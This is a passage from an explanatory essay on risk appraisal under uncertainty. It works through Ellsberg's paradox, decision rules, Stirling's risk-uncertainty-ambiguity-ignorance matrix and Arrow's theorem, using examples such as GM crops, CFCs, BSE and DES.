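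Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that the behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not wish to obey Savage's postulates in such cases. They act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. This challenged Savage directly, because he had invited readers to test his postulates by asking themselves, on reflection, whether they wanted to follow them.

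Bayesians can reply that these people are making a mistake, because their preferences can lead them to abandon their own plans. Suppose the experimenter first announces whether the ball is yellow. Someone who chose D planned, in effect, to bet on black if it wasn't. Once they hear that it isn't, they are choosing between red and black, and if they preferred A to B, they may well want to switch to red, even though they had expected the announcement. So Ellsberg's case shows that thoughtful people can make choices from which nobody can infer probabilities, but it leaves open whether they ought to.

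### Ranges of probability

A middle position drops the step of the betting argument that required the toxicologist to name a single price at which she would either buy or sell. People often have two prices. She might pay up to £20 for the ticket on harm and refuse to sell it for less than £40. If her matching prices for the other ticket are £60 and £80, the bookmaker cannot trap her, because she would pay at most £80 for two tickets that together return £100. Her beliefs then correspond to a probability of harm between 20% and 40%. Theories of imprecise probability work with such ranges, or with sets of probability distributions.

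Ranges of probability also explain the choices at Ellsberg's urn. The chance of drawing black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. With the least favourable mixture for each bet, the average payout is about $33 for A, nothing for B, about $33 for C and about $67 for D. Anyone who judges a bet by its worst average will choose A over B and D over C.

But a range may not rank the options, in which case the decision-maker needs a further rule. The ends of a range can also be as hard to defend as a single figure. If the toxicologist cannot justify 30%, she may not be able to justify 20% and 40% either.

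The statistician Leonard Smith and the economist Nicholas Stern suggest a way round some of this difficulty in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy* (2011). They accept that a scientist may have a subjective probability but think it too "flimsy" to bet on. They argue that a probability is fit for use in a decision if the people relying on it judge it to be robust, meaning that it would serve well under a wide range of conditions. People can use Bayes' theorem to revise probabilities consistently, but not to determine whether a given probability is robust. Smith and Stern therefore propose asking scientists an easier question, such as whether the chance of some climate outcome is below half a percent, instead of asking for the exact chance.

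### Decision rules and a table of payoffs

Decision theorists have also devised rules that need no probabilities. Suppose a regulator is considering the crop spray and has three options, with these invented net benefits in millions of pounds:

| Option | If the spray is benign | If it is harmful | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast rollout | 100 | −80 | 100 |
| Staged rollout | 60 | 10 | 40 |
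| No rollout | 20 | 20 | 80 |

An optimistic regulator can use maximax and choose the option with the best possible result, which is fast rollout, at 100. A cautious one can use maximin and choose the option whose worst result is least bad, which is no rollout, at 20. Minimax regret, which Savage himself proposed in 1951, is based on the gap between each result and the best the regulator could have had in the same circumstances. If the spray is harmful, fast rollout brings −80 when no rollout would have brought 20, a regret of 100. Staged rollout has the smallest maximum regret, 40, so a regulator using this rule would choose it.

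Three respectable rules therefore lead to three different options, and each rule has a weakness. Under maximin, the regulator would reject the spray even if the chance of harm were one in a million. Under minimax regret, the choice can change when someone adds an option that nobody wants. Suppose a company proposes a crash programme worth 170 if the spray is benign and −200 if it is harmful. The largest regrets become 100 for fast rollout, 110 for staged, 150 for none and 220 for the crash programme, so minimax regret now leads to fast rollout. Even when the regulator avoids probabilities, framing still affects the result through the list of options.

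Expected values are more informative here, as long as nobody insists on a single probability. If q is the chance that the spray is harmful, the expected benefit is 100 − 180q for fast rollout, 60 − 50q for staged rollout and 20 for none. An adviser can therefore tell the regulator that fast rollout is best if the chance of harm is below about 31%, staged rollout from there to 80%, and no rollout above 80%. This advice is plural and conditional, and it uses the ordinary arithmetic of risk assessment. The regulator can also ask experts whether the chance of harm is below 31%, which is the kind of question that Smith and Stern recommend. Experts may agree on that even if they cannot agree on the chance itself.

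The advice depends on the payoffs. Someone who cares more about wild bees might put the loss from a harmful fast rollout at 200 instead of 80. If the other figures stay the same, fast rollout is best only when the probability of harm is below 16%. No information about that probability would settle which loss to use.

### Stirling's reply to the Bayesians

Stirling accepts that people can produce probabilities under uncertainty, but objects to the claim that probabilistic reasoning can then yield one objective figure. Different people's judgements may be equally plausible, and an adviser who chooses one or averages them conceals the range of judgements.

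A one-line recommendation based on an average can hide how much experts disagree and how easily the recommendation could change. Suppose one toxicologist puts the chance of harm from the crop spray at 10% and another puts it at 50%. The adviser uses the average, 30%, which gives fast rollout an expected benefit of 46 and staged rollout 45, and recommends fast rollout. Fast rollout would be ahead by 27 using the first toxicologist's figure, but staged rollout would be ahead by 25 using the second's. If the adviser gave the second toxicologist 55% of the weight instead of half, the recommendation would change to staged rollout.

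One Bayesian answer is that people who start with different probabilities usually end up close after seeing enough of the same evidence. This works well for a drug in its third large trial but helps little before anyone has used the spray on a farm. A Bayesian can also point out that the regulator has to choose. If she maximises expected benefit and approves fast rollout, she is acting as if the chance of harm were below 31%, even if she has never stated a probability.

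That second point is sound, but it applies to committing to a decision. The betting argument and Savage's theorem describe a single agent who must choose, whereas a panel of toxicologists who disagree can advise the regulator without settling on one probability. She may need one in the end, but they can still tell her which probabilities lead to which decision. So, despite the Bayesian objection, a version of Stirling's line is still useful for appraisal if it is drawn where informed people's probabilities differ enough to change which option is best.

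Stirling's stronger statements are harder to defend, including his 2003 claim that options under uncertainty cannot be ranked even in relative terms. Staged rollout beats no rollout whenever the chance of harm is below 80%, so both toxicologists can rank those two. An option with payoffs of 50 or 5 would lose to staged rollout whatever the probability. Renn's (2003) *Review of "The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal"* praised Stirling's paper but described probabilistic methods as partly valid under uncertainty, which fits the example better. By 2012 Stirling was calling such methods potentially powerful tools where analysts acknowledge subjectivity.

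His reply also depends on the words "equally plausible". If the first toxicologist has a much better record of predicting which sprays cause harm, there is good reason to give her figure more weight. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne describe formal methods for drawing probabilities from experts and then checking them against what happens. They add that using numbers could reveal disagreements that people miss when they use the same word. Two people may both call a danger "negligible" when one means one chance in a hundred and the other means one in a million. In that case, asking for probabilities opens up the question. But they also note that probabilistic methods can make it harder for the public to take part.

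### One word with several meanings

Ellsberg's title uses "ambiguity" for situations in which people lack good information about probabilities. Most decision theorists have followed him, and their "ambiguity aversion" is a dislike of unknown odds. Stirling calls that condition uncertainty and keeps "ambiguity" for disagreement about outcomes. A reader who moves between the two literatures can easily take evidence about urns for evidence about values. The main terms compare roughly as follows:

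| Situation | Stirling | Decision theorists after Ellsberg | Smith and Stern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound probabilities | Risk | Risk | Imprecision |
| Agreed outcomes without sound probabilities | Uncertainty | Ambiguity | Ambiguity |
| Disagreement about the value of outcomes | Ambiguity | Different utilities | Indeterminacy |
| Outcomes nobody has listed | Ignorance | Unawareness | Ambiguity |

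*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites a scheme for clinical decisions that adds to the confusion, because it again uses "ambiguity" to mean not knowing the probabilities. Smith and Stern also use "indeterminacy" differently from Wynne, whose use concerned findings that people apply beyond the conditions that produced them.

"Deep uncertainty", a popular term in climate and infrastructure planning, covers several cells of the matrix. In an influential 2003 definition by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its important variables, or the value of the outcomes. The first two conditions overlap with Stirling's uncertainty and the third with his ambiguity, while a serious enough gap in the model amounts to ignorance. The term is convenient for a planner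 who faces all these problems. It is less useful for deciding what to do next, because a disagreement about a flood model may call for more measurements, unlike a disagreement about whose homes to protect.

Some other schemes put uncertainty on a single scale. *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* compares Stirling's four types with five levels of uncertainty proposed by Warren Walker and colleagues. A scale shows better than the matrix that knowledge can be slightly or very incomplete. But it has no natural place for ambiguity, as in the case of the two farmers, who know exactly where the pollen went.

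### Objections to the axes

One difficulty with the matrix is that its axes are not independent. A probability is always the probability of some outcome, so it is odd for the ambiguity cell to combine problematic outcomes with unproblematic probabilities. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which concerns guidance from the European Food Safety Authority, assessors cannot quantify uncertainty about a badly defined question, so they should define their questions well. Stirling can answer that ambiguity arises even about events that are certain or have already happened. For example, farmers can agree that pollen has reached an organic field and still disagree about what to call it. The authority's advice is sensible, but somebody has to choose the definition, and replacing "is this crop harmful?" with "how much pollen travels more than 50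 metres?" settles part of the dispute.

The axis of possibilities also combines different things. Stirling has labelled it "possibilities", "outcomes" and "magnitudes" at different times. Renn's review describes ambiguity as a condition in which scientists know the probabilities but the extent of the damage is unclear. On that reading, not knowing how many people a burst dam would drown is a case of ambiguity. But it fits better under uncertainty, because engineers could narrow the gap with a better flood map and express what remained as a range of probabilities. Stirling's examples of ambiguity mostly concern what people should count and how they should compare it, so a useful check is whether the disagreement would continue if everyone had the same complete facts.

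Neither axis comes with a test for when knowledge is "problematic", so a well-tested claim can look like an open question simply because some people still dispute it. In the vaccination example in their 2007 paper, Stirling and colleagues listed under uncertainty the possibility that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine harmed a small group of susceptible children whom broad studies would miss. The evidence against a link with autism was already strong by then. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues reported on more than 650,000 Danish children and found no higher rate of autism among the vaccinated, even among those with autistic siblings.

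Stirling says that the matrix does not sort knowledge into objectively better and worse conditions, and that how people regard a body of knowledge is "inherently subjective". This makes the matrix more modest, but it weakens one of his frequent criticisms. If the cells record how people regard their knowledge, a risk assessor who confidently works in the risk cell has not made a demonstrable error. To show that she has, a critic needs a standard outside the matrix. Smith and Stern's robustness test could provide one, since it checks whether her probability would hold under a different model or expert.

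Most versions of the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against serious threats before the science is settled, apply only where there is "scientific uncertainty". The Norwegian risk scholar Terje Aven (2011) argues in *On Different Types of Uncertainties in the Context of the Precautionary Principle* that the meaning of this phrase is unclear and that uncertainty about a threat is too weak a condition. He relates scientific uncertainty to different interpretations of probability, to the distinction between chance variation and lack of knowledge, and to the difficulty of building an accurate model of cause and effect. Stirling's axis of probabilities does not separate these problems. For example, a toxicologist may be unable to say which farm worker will fall ill because illness varies from person to person, or because nobody understands how the spray affects the body.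 More research helps much more with the second problem.

Stirling replies to such complaints that the names and divisions are secondary to his aim of stopping regulators from treating every gap in knowledge as a risk. A proposal from Aven's wider work would serve the same purpose. He suggests that assessors report each probability with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is, much as Keynes separated probability from weight. The toxicologist could then say "30%, on weak evidence", and the regulator would not have to decide whether the figure belonged to risk or uncertainty. This refinement would improve the axis of probabilities but not the other axis, because a regulator with a perfectly reliable count of dead bees would still have to decide how many of them a better harvest is worth.

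## Ambiguity: disagreement about what counts

In 2003 British scientists published the first results of the Farm Scale Evaluations, a set of government-funded trials of GM crops. They had split about 60 fields of each crop in half, sowing one half with an ordinary variety and the other with a GM variety that survives a powerful weedkiller. In the beet and spring oilseed rape fields, the GM halves had fewer weeds. The scientists had counted the weeds, so nobody needed to estimate a probability. Weeds compete with the crop, but their seeds feed skylarks, so people who accepted the count could still disagree about whether the GM crop had done good or harm.

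Ambiguity can therefore remain after the outcome is known. Stirling and colleagues trace it to several choices appraisers make about outcomes and to the question the appraisers set out to answer.

### What appraisers count, and how

Much of the dispute over GM crops is about which outcomes an appraisal should consider. Stirling lists rival meanings of harm, including damage to health, ecosystems, indigenous food cultures and rural livelihoods, as well as control of intellectual property. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, which sets out a framework from the International Risk Governance Council, describes a similar choice between considering only the health and environmental effects of GM organisms and also including economic concentration and dependence on large suppliers. Suppose a seed company's contract forbids farmers to replant what they harvest. Anyone can read the contract,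 but it enters the appraisal only if someone decides that dependence on a supplier is a harm.

How an appraisal divides outcomes into categories can also change which option ranks first. Suppose a planner scores a wind farm and a gas plant out of ten, with higher scores for less harm, and gives every category the same weight. The wind farm gets 9 for health and 4 for local environment, an average of 6.5. The gas plant gets 4 and 7, an average of 5.5. The planner then divides local environment into landscape, birds, noise and land use, and each plant keeps its old environmental score in all four. The wind farm's average falls to 5 and the gas plant's rises to 6.4. The planner can restore the original averages by splitting the old category's weight among the four new ones, but that requires judging that health and local environment deserve equal weight.

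People can also disagree about an appraisal's boundaries in space and time. The Sardar Sarovar dam in western India supplies electricity and water, and many people in the dry district of Kutch saw it as the only solution to their water shortages. Stirling and colleagues report that only 2% of Kutch stood to benefit, with much of that water going to industry and large irrigated farms. An appraiser who counts benefits across every area the dam serves could recommend it, while one who considers only Kutch's poor farmers and herders might favour local rainwater collection.

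People who agree that deaths matter can still disagree about how to measure them. In a hypothetical comparison, pollution from a coal plant shortens the lives of 100 elderly people by a year each, while a dam failure kills ten people who would each have lived another fifty years. Coal is ten times worse by number of deaths, but the dam is five times worse by years of life lost. An appraiser could not decide which measure to use by collecting more accurate medical records.

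Appraisers then have to compare different kinds of harm to different victims. Stirling asks what kind of expertise could settle the relative importance of injury and illness, workers and other citizens, or humans and animals. Suppose a GM crop needs a milder spray, which spares farm workers 20 cases of skin disease a year, but its weed-free fields leave the district with 500 fewer pairs of skylarks. The crop is an improvement only if preventing one case is worth more than 25 pairs of skylarks. A dermatologist can check the disease figure and an ornithologist can check the skylark figure, but neither has special knowledge of whether preventing the disease justifies losing the birds.

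Traditional cost-benefit studies of dams already contained answers to such questions. According to Stirling and colleagues, these studies gave men's economic activities more weight than women's. The studies also reduced the politics to a balance between the nation as a whole and a small minority who had to sacrifice their interests.

Finally, appraisers can ask different questions about the same option. Stirling lists several that a regulator might ask, including "what is best?", "is this safe?" and the routine "is this worse than what we have now?" Suppose today's maize fields score 40 on a wildlife index, GM maize scores 55 and organic maize 80, and the regulator regards 60 as the minimum for safety. GM maize is better than what farmers have now, but it fails the safety standard and scores lower than organic maize. The regulator could approve GM maize, reject it or promote organic maize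 instead, depending on which question it asks.

A version of this problem arose in the Farm Scale Evaluations. Maize was the exception in the 2003 results because the GM halves had more weeds and so more food for wildlife. But farmers had treated most of the conventional maize with atrazine or a related weedkiller, and the European Union was about to withdraw atrazine, so the comparison was correct for current practice but would soon be out of date. Joe Perry and colleagues re-examined the data in 2004 and concluded that the ban would probably reduce the advantage of GM maize without removing it. Better analysis helped a good deal here, once someone had chosen the new baseline.

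### Evidence, values and words

People can disagree about what a result means or, once they agree on its meaning, about what to do. Renn and Klinke (2015), in *Complexity, Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Inclusive Risk Governance*, call these interpretative and normative ambiguity. Renn (2018), in *Inclusive Resilience*, describes interpretative ambiguity as variation among legitimate interpretations of the same data. In the beet fields, two ecologists might accept the same drop in weed numbers but disagree about whether it is an adverse effect or an ordinary fluctuation, which is interpretative ambiguity. If they agree that skylarks will decline but disagree about whether cheaper sugar justifies it, the ambiguity is normative.

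*Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* gives passive smoking as an example of normative ambiguity. The harm is fairly simple and well established, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what people may impose on one another. The same work describes nuclear energy as highly ambiguous but relatively free of uncertainty, which fits running reactors better than burying their waste.

Its leading example of interpretative ambiguity, exposure to low doses of radiation, is less convincing. Scientists disagree about whether very small doses cause cancer in proportion to their size or are harmless below some threshold. Most of this disagreement would disappear if everyone had complete facts about how radiation affects the body, so it is closer to uncertainty in Stirling's sense. A separate interpretative category is easier to justify when people have all the facts and still disagree about whether,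 say, a slight change in blood chemistry is an injury.

Johansen and Rausand (2014), who work on engineering risk, argue in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* that the two kinds of ambiguity overlap. They also object that Renn's colleagues consider only how people interpret finished results, although rival assumptions have already shaped the assessment by then. They propose three categories instead. They keep normative ambiguity, which involves conflicting values. Contextual ambiguity arises when analysts work from different but legitimate premises, such as different boundaries for the system, and linguistic ambiguity arises when a statement has more than one possible meaning. None of the three is ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense of unknown odds.

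Linguistic ambiguity is the easiest kind to resolve. One shopper may take "GM-free" on a packet of flour to mean that it contains no GM material, while the miller means less than 0.9%. Printing the figure on the packet removes the misunderstanding. Vagueness is slightly different because it leaves readers unsure of any definite meaning, as when a rule requires a "reasonable" distance between GM and organic fields. Specifying the distance in metres resolves this too.

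A definition does not settle which figure to choose, however. An organic grower who would lose customers over any trace of GM material has a reason to reject 0.9%, even if the miller prints it clearly. Johansen and Rausand warn that people can disguise conflicts of value as conflicts about the quality or interpretation of facts. People also treat factual mistakes as legitimate perspectives. That could have happened in Kutch, where some people blamed the water shortage on declining rainfall. Stirling and colleagues report that sixty years of records showed erratic rain without evidence of a decline.

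### Arrow's theorem

Stirling and colleagues go further than saying that ambiguity is common and hard to resolve. They say that Nobel-winning work on rational choice has shown that analysis alone cannot guarantee a definitive answer. The work is a theorem that the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Stirling usually states the argument in a sentence or two, but it seems to need these steps:

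1. Under ambiguity, people who accept the same evidence can reasonably rank the options differently.
2. To give society one definitive answer, an analyst has to combine their rankings into a single ranking.
3. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions in every case.
4. Therefore no method of analysis can guarantee a definitive answer.
5. Therefore the idea of a definitive science-based decision contradicts itself.

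In 2010, Stirling called definitive science-based decisions "a fundamental contradiction in terms". In 2012 he wrote, more carefully, that no general form of analysis can guarantee uniquely optimal answers across specific cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out the conditions in their modern form. In plain words, they are:

- The method works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
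- It always produces an order from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking puts it higher.
- There is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- The combined order of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where they place a third.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. The simplest illustration is a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the 18th century. Suppose a ministry asks three advisers to rank GM maize (A), conventional maize (B) and organic maize (C). They agree on yields, prices and pesticide use, but care about different things:

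| Adviser | Main concern | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer | Low costs | A (GM) | B (conventional) | C (organic) |
| Exporter | Customers who refuse GM food | B (conventional) | C (organic) | A (GM) |
| Ecologist | Fewer insecticides | C (organic) | A (GM) | B (conventional) |

The ministry takes a vote on each pair. The farmer and the ecologist prefer GM to conventional, so GM wins by two votes to one. The farmer and the exporter prefer conventional to organic, so conventional wins. The exporter and the ecologist prefer organic to GM, so organic wins. The majority preferences form a cycle, although each adviser's own ranking is consistent.

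The outcome would depend on the order of the votes. If the ministry starts with GM against conventional, GM wins and then loses to organic. If it starts with conventional against organic, GM wins in the end, and if it starts with GM against organic, conventional does. An official who knows the rankings can therefore choose the crop by setting the order of the votes.

Other methods avoid the circle but violate a different condition. Suppose the ministry gives two points for each first place and one for each second. All three crops tie with three points. The farmer then hears of a better conventional variety and moves conventional maize to the top, above GM. Now conventional has four points, organic three and GM two. Organic has moved ahead of GM, although none of the advisers has changed their mind about organic against GM. The points method therefore violates the condition about third options.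 Arrow proved that every possible method violates at least one of the conditions.

### What the theorem proves about appraisal

Majority voting does not always produce a circle. If two of the three advisers share a ranking, majority voting produces that ranking. Three people can rank three options without ties in 216 combinations, and 12 of those, about 6%, produce a circle. Real rankings are not random, so the true frequency could be higher or lower.

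In some disputes, majority voting cannot produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose the advisers are choosing whether to leave 20, 100 or 500 metres between GM and organic fields. Each has a favourite distance and likes the others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters and preferences like these, majority voting always ranks the options consistently and the middle voter's favourite wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards this pattern. So the public discussion that Stirling recommends for ambiguity might make a single answer easier to reach.

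But Black's result requires everyone to see the options as points on the same line. That is reasonable for people who disagree only about the distance between fields. It is less likely when a farmer thinks the dispute is about costs, an exporter thinks it is about customers and an ecologist thinks it is about insects. Black's result is therefore least likely to apply to the deeper kinds of ambiguity that Stirling describes.

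A different way out is to collect more information than rankings. Arrow's framework leaves out how strongly people feel, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. If the ministry rejects that assumption, it can ask each adviser to score the crops from 0 to 100 and add the results:

| Adviser | GM | Conventional | Organic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farmer | 100 | 50 | 0 |
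| Exporter | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Ecologist | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 160 |

Organic maize wins, and the circle is gone. But adding the scores assumes that a point means the same for each adviser. The farmer might lose his farm if the ministry makes the wrong choice, while the exporter would lose only a small part of her income. GM wins with 250 points if the farmer's scores count double, and conventional maize wins with 250 if the exporter's do. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility returns when each person's scores can be rescaled independently, so scores are not enough without a way of comparing people. Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the common scale, which tends to give more influence to people who can afford to pay.

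A single decision-maker, such as a minister, can also avoid the problem by reading all three rankings and then applying her own values, without combining the advisers' preferences by any rule. The law may have made part of the judgement for her, for example by requiring her to put human health first. She could still run into a similar circle if the crops rank differently on costs, exports and wildlife and she does not know how to trade one against another. Putting health first solves this by letting one criterion always prevail. Arrow's conditions forbid a person from dominating in this way, but a food regulator can reasonably give one criterion priority.

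The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two options. A regulator deciding only whether to approve a GM crop can put it to a majority vote and satisfy every condition, but one deciding which way of growing maize is best has at least three options and no such assurance. Regulators who favour narrow questions could cite this as support, though the theorem doesn't show whether the narrow question is the right one.

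Steps one to four of Stirling's argument are defensible if "guarantee" means success in every possible case and "analysis" means combining rankings under Arrow's conditions. The fifth step does not follow, because a contradiction in terms has no instances, and in many cases people with different values rank the same option first, or the law sets the aim and the evidence shows which option meets it best.

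The fifth step would also count against elections and citizens' juries, because Arrow's theorem covers them as well as expert committees. The political scientist William Riker concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Stirling would presumably not go that far, since he recommends public participation. He can reply that he wants participants to map their differences, which the theorem does not prevent.

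A more modest claim survives, which is that each way around Arrow's theorem requires a further value judgement. Arrow himself called his conditions "value judgments". To avoid his result, somebody has to decide that the dispute has only one dimension, that the farmer's points are worth as much as the ecologist's, that health comes first or that two options are enough. Field trials and toxicology cannot settle these questions. Stirling could have reached much the same conclusion from the skylarks and the skin disease alone, but the theorem also provides a reply to analysts who hope that a neutral formula for combining everyone's values will make the judgement unnecessary.

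### Putting ambiguity to use

Johansen and Rausand turn their three categories into a procedure for engineers. Assessors use checklists at each stage to find where people might interpret the risk information differently, and trace each difference to its source. They then rate the remaining ambiguity as high, medium or low. If it is high and mainly linguistic, they rewrite the assessment with the people who will use it, and a manager can then decide in the usual way. If it is mainly contextual, they compare alternative descriptions of the risk with experts and other stakeholders. If it is mainly normative, the assessment informs a discussion of values. Johansen and Rausand call the procedure coarse and present it as a starting point for research. Its main advantage is that it would stop engineers from offering another definition when people already understand one another but still disagree.

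Lazurko, Haider and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing ambiguity in sustainability science*, start with the researcher instead. They draw on critical systems thinking, which holds that any description of a system depends on someone's choice of boundaries. Their "Reflexive Boundary Critique" is a set of questions about the researcher, the system and the effects of the research. For each, the questions cover motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. Researchers answer most of the questions twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. An engineer planning a dam might answer that irrigators and electricity users have a stake in the river, and then that herders downstream ought to have one too. The difference between the two answers shows a choice of boundary that the engineer needs to justify.

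Four co-authors tried the questions on their own projects. Jamila Haider had planned to compare dairy farms in the Austrian Alps and draw general lessons for food production. She ended up working with one farmer, who milks his cows once a day while everyone else in the valley milks more often. His cows give somewhat less milk, so he would do badly in a study that measured output. But he aims to produce "just enough" for a good life, and by that measure the farm is a success. In northern Australia, Simon West helped Indigenous rangers build a monitoring system around their own methods. This arguably made the system more legitimate to the rangers, but perhaps harder for some outside scientists and officials to understand.

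These are researchers' reflections on their own work, and they do not compare projects that used the questions with projects that did not. They are reasonable evidence that the questions can expose hidden choices, but little evidence that the questions lead to better decisions. Lazurko and colleagues also decline to define ambiguity exactly, and treat it as something always present that researchers must deal with. Their approach is therefore less useful than Johansen and Rausand's for separating confusion over words from conflict over values, but better at getting appraisers to examine their own part in the result. Hakkarainen and Lazurko (2025), in *Entanglements of knowledge and action in sustainability science*, return to this kind of self-examination when some researchers want sustainability scientists to engage more actively in social change, including through advocacy. Scientists who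 campaign for a reform have even more reason to state what they count as an improvement.

Anita Lazurko's project shows how a careful method can still hide ambiguity. She built scenarios for the Red River Basin, which the United States and Canada share, by combining scientific and local knowledge in a single model. Where people's views were incompatible, she checked them against published research and kept scenarios that held up under the different assumptions. This helped make the results credible to the influential organisations in the basin. But participants who wanted more radical change found the scenarios somewhat claustrophobic, and Lazurko concluded that her method might have excluded futures that seem plausible only to people who do not share the dominant view.

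## Ignorance: outcomes nobody has listed

Under ignorance, at least one important outcome is missing from the list. By contrast, the three advisers who ranked ways of growing maize disagreed about which outcomes mattered, but they all knew about the same outcomes. Stirling and colleagues give cancer as a typical subject of uncertainty rather than ignorance, because a toxicologist who does not know how likely a chemical is to cause cancer still knows to test for it.

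Their definition leaves open whose list of outcomes counts. The European Environment Agency addresses this by distinguishing societal ignorance, where nobody has the missing knowledge, from institutional ignorance, where somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. The petrol additive MTBE is a clear case of institutional ignorance. It came into use based on specialist knowledge of engines, combustion and air pollution. The people appraising it largely disregarded available information that it persisted in water and gave the water a strong taste and smell. Better communication could have solved that problem, whereas societal ignorance calls for research and for technologies that people can change later.

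In *Towards Innovation Democracy*, Stirling (2014) gives three main examples of "unknown unknowns": chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), mad cow disease (BSE) and chemicals that disrupt hormones. The historical record supports some of these examples better than others.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs replaced refrigerants that were more hazardous in ordinary ways, and they are almost inert at ground level. This stability lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in a repeating cycle of reactions. NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* reports that some CFCs can survive in the atmosphere for more than a century. F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published the mechanism in 1974, so the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* treat the years before then as the period of ignorance.

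This is the best of the three examples, though scientists had begun to close the gap in knowledge by 1974. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* records fears in 1970 and 1971 that supersonic aircraft would harm the ozone layer. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) adds that the chemist Paul Crutzen and others were warning about nitrogen from human activities in the same period. Some scientists therefore already considered ozone loss possible, but they had not yet identified CFCs as a cause.

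After 1974 the problem was mainly uncertainty. The agency complains that regulators neglected it until they had firm evidence of damage, but this is too harsh on the United States, which banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. Most scientists expected the ozone layer to thin gradually, but nobody had foreseen the reactions on polar ice clouds that open a deep hole over Antarctica each spring. Satellite instruments recorded the loss, but analysts thought the readings suspect and set them aside. Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the hole in 1985, and the agency describes their discovery as a by-product of other work. Farman later wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that society had been hurrying too fast to notice signs of a dead end.

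### Mad cow disease

BSE is a weaker example of ignorance, because experts had named the general danger, though nobody had predicted this particular cattle disease. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone, in *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*, use documents from the official inquiry to show who knew what. In the mid-1970s the US Department of Agriculture decided to keep sheep with scrapie, a related brain disease, out of food and animal feed, partly because of a possible link with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in humans. In 1979 a British royal commission recommended minimum standards for processing slaughterhouse waste into feed, because the practice could spread infections. The incoming government dropped the proposed rules.

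Vets at the Ministry of Agriculture recognised that BSE might infect people as soon as they diagnosed it in 1986, though they thought the probability acceptably slight. From then on, the danger to humans was a matter of uncertainty. The ministry kept what it knew to itself, and the government's Chief Medical Officer heard about the disease only in March 1988, 17 months later. One department's secrecy had produced institutional ignorance in another. Aldy and Viscusi (2013), in *Risk Regulation Lessons from Mad Cows*, write that the government and health officials "failed to identify the risk to humans", which is true of the health department before 1988 but not of the vets.

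Some knowledge was missing because nobody had looked for it. The ministry assumed that cows did not pass BSE to their calves, but research on this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. An experiment to see whether cattle would catch BSE from feed infected with scrapie did not start until 1996. Meanwhile, the government cited the lack of evidence as reassurance. Stirling suggests asking, before anyone does this, how visible the evidence would be if the harm existed and how hard anyone has searched for it.

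Van Zwanenberg and Millstone estimate that keeping visibly sick cattle out of human food up to mid-1988 would have cost about £1.5 million in compensation. By 1998, the BSE crisis was forecast to cost British agricultural departments £4.2 billion. Comparing the two figures overstates the benefit of early action, because meat from infected cattle that still looked healthy would have reached the shops anyway. *The Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE) Epidemic in the United Kingdom* (Cleeland, 2018) puts the British death toll from the human form of the disease at 164.

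### Chemicals that disrupt hormones

Doctors prescribed diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. Years later, some daughters of the women who had taken it developed a rare vaginal cancer. The European Environment Agency describes this as a complete surprise, and says much the same about tributyltin, a ship paint ingredient that built up in top predators. Both seem to be cases of societal ignorance. Stirling also uses hormone-disrupting chemicals as an example of uncertainty. The two labels are consistent if they refer to different dates, because once scientists had discovered this type of harm, regulators knew what to look for but not which chemicals would cause it, or at what dose.

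Doctors also kept prescribing DES after trials in 1953 showed that it did not prevent miscarriages in certain groups of women and was harmful. Bans came only 20 to 30 years later. If doctors had acted on the trials, they could have prevented some of the cancers without foreseeing any of them. Checking whether a product has the benefits its makers claim is therefore a useful defence against unknown harms, because a product that does no good is not worth even a small chance of unforeseen harm.

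### A probability for "something else"

An appraiser who accepts that her list may be incomplete could add "something else" to it, with a probability of, say, 2%. The probabilities would again add up to 100%, and she could do the usual calculation.

But the calculation also needs a size for each outcome, and she cannot estimate the size of an event she has not imagined. If she adds the same reserve to every option, the ranking doesn't change. She will also have trouble updating the probability of "something else", because Bayes' theorem requires her to know how likely the new evidence would be if each outcome on the list were true. Nobody can say how likely a strange satellite reading would be if "something else" were true, because that covers everything from a broken sensor to a hole in the ozone layer.

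There is still a good case for the reserve. Builders add a contingency to their budgets because past projects overran, without predicting what will go wrong on the next one. A regulator could likewise ask how often similar chemicals turned out to have unlisted effects in the past. An analyst who has left room for an unlisted outcome also has a reason to check an anomaly, such as an odd ozone reading, before discarding it.

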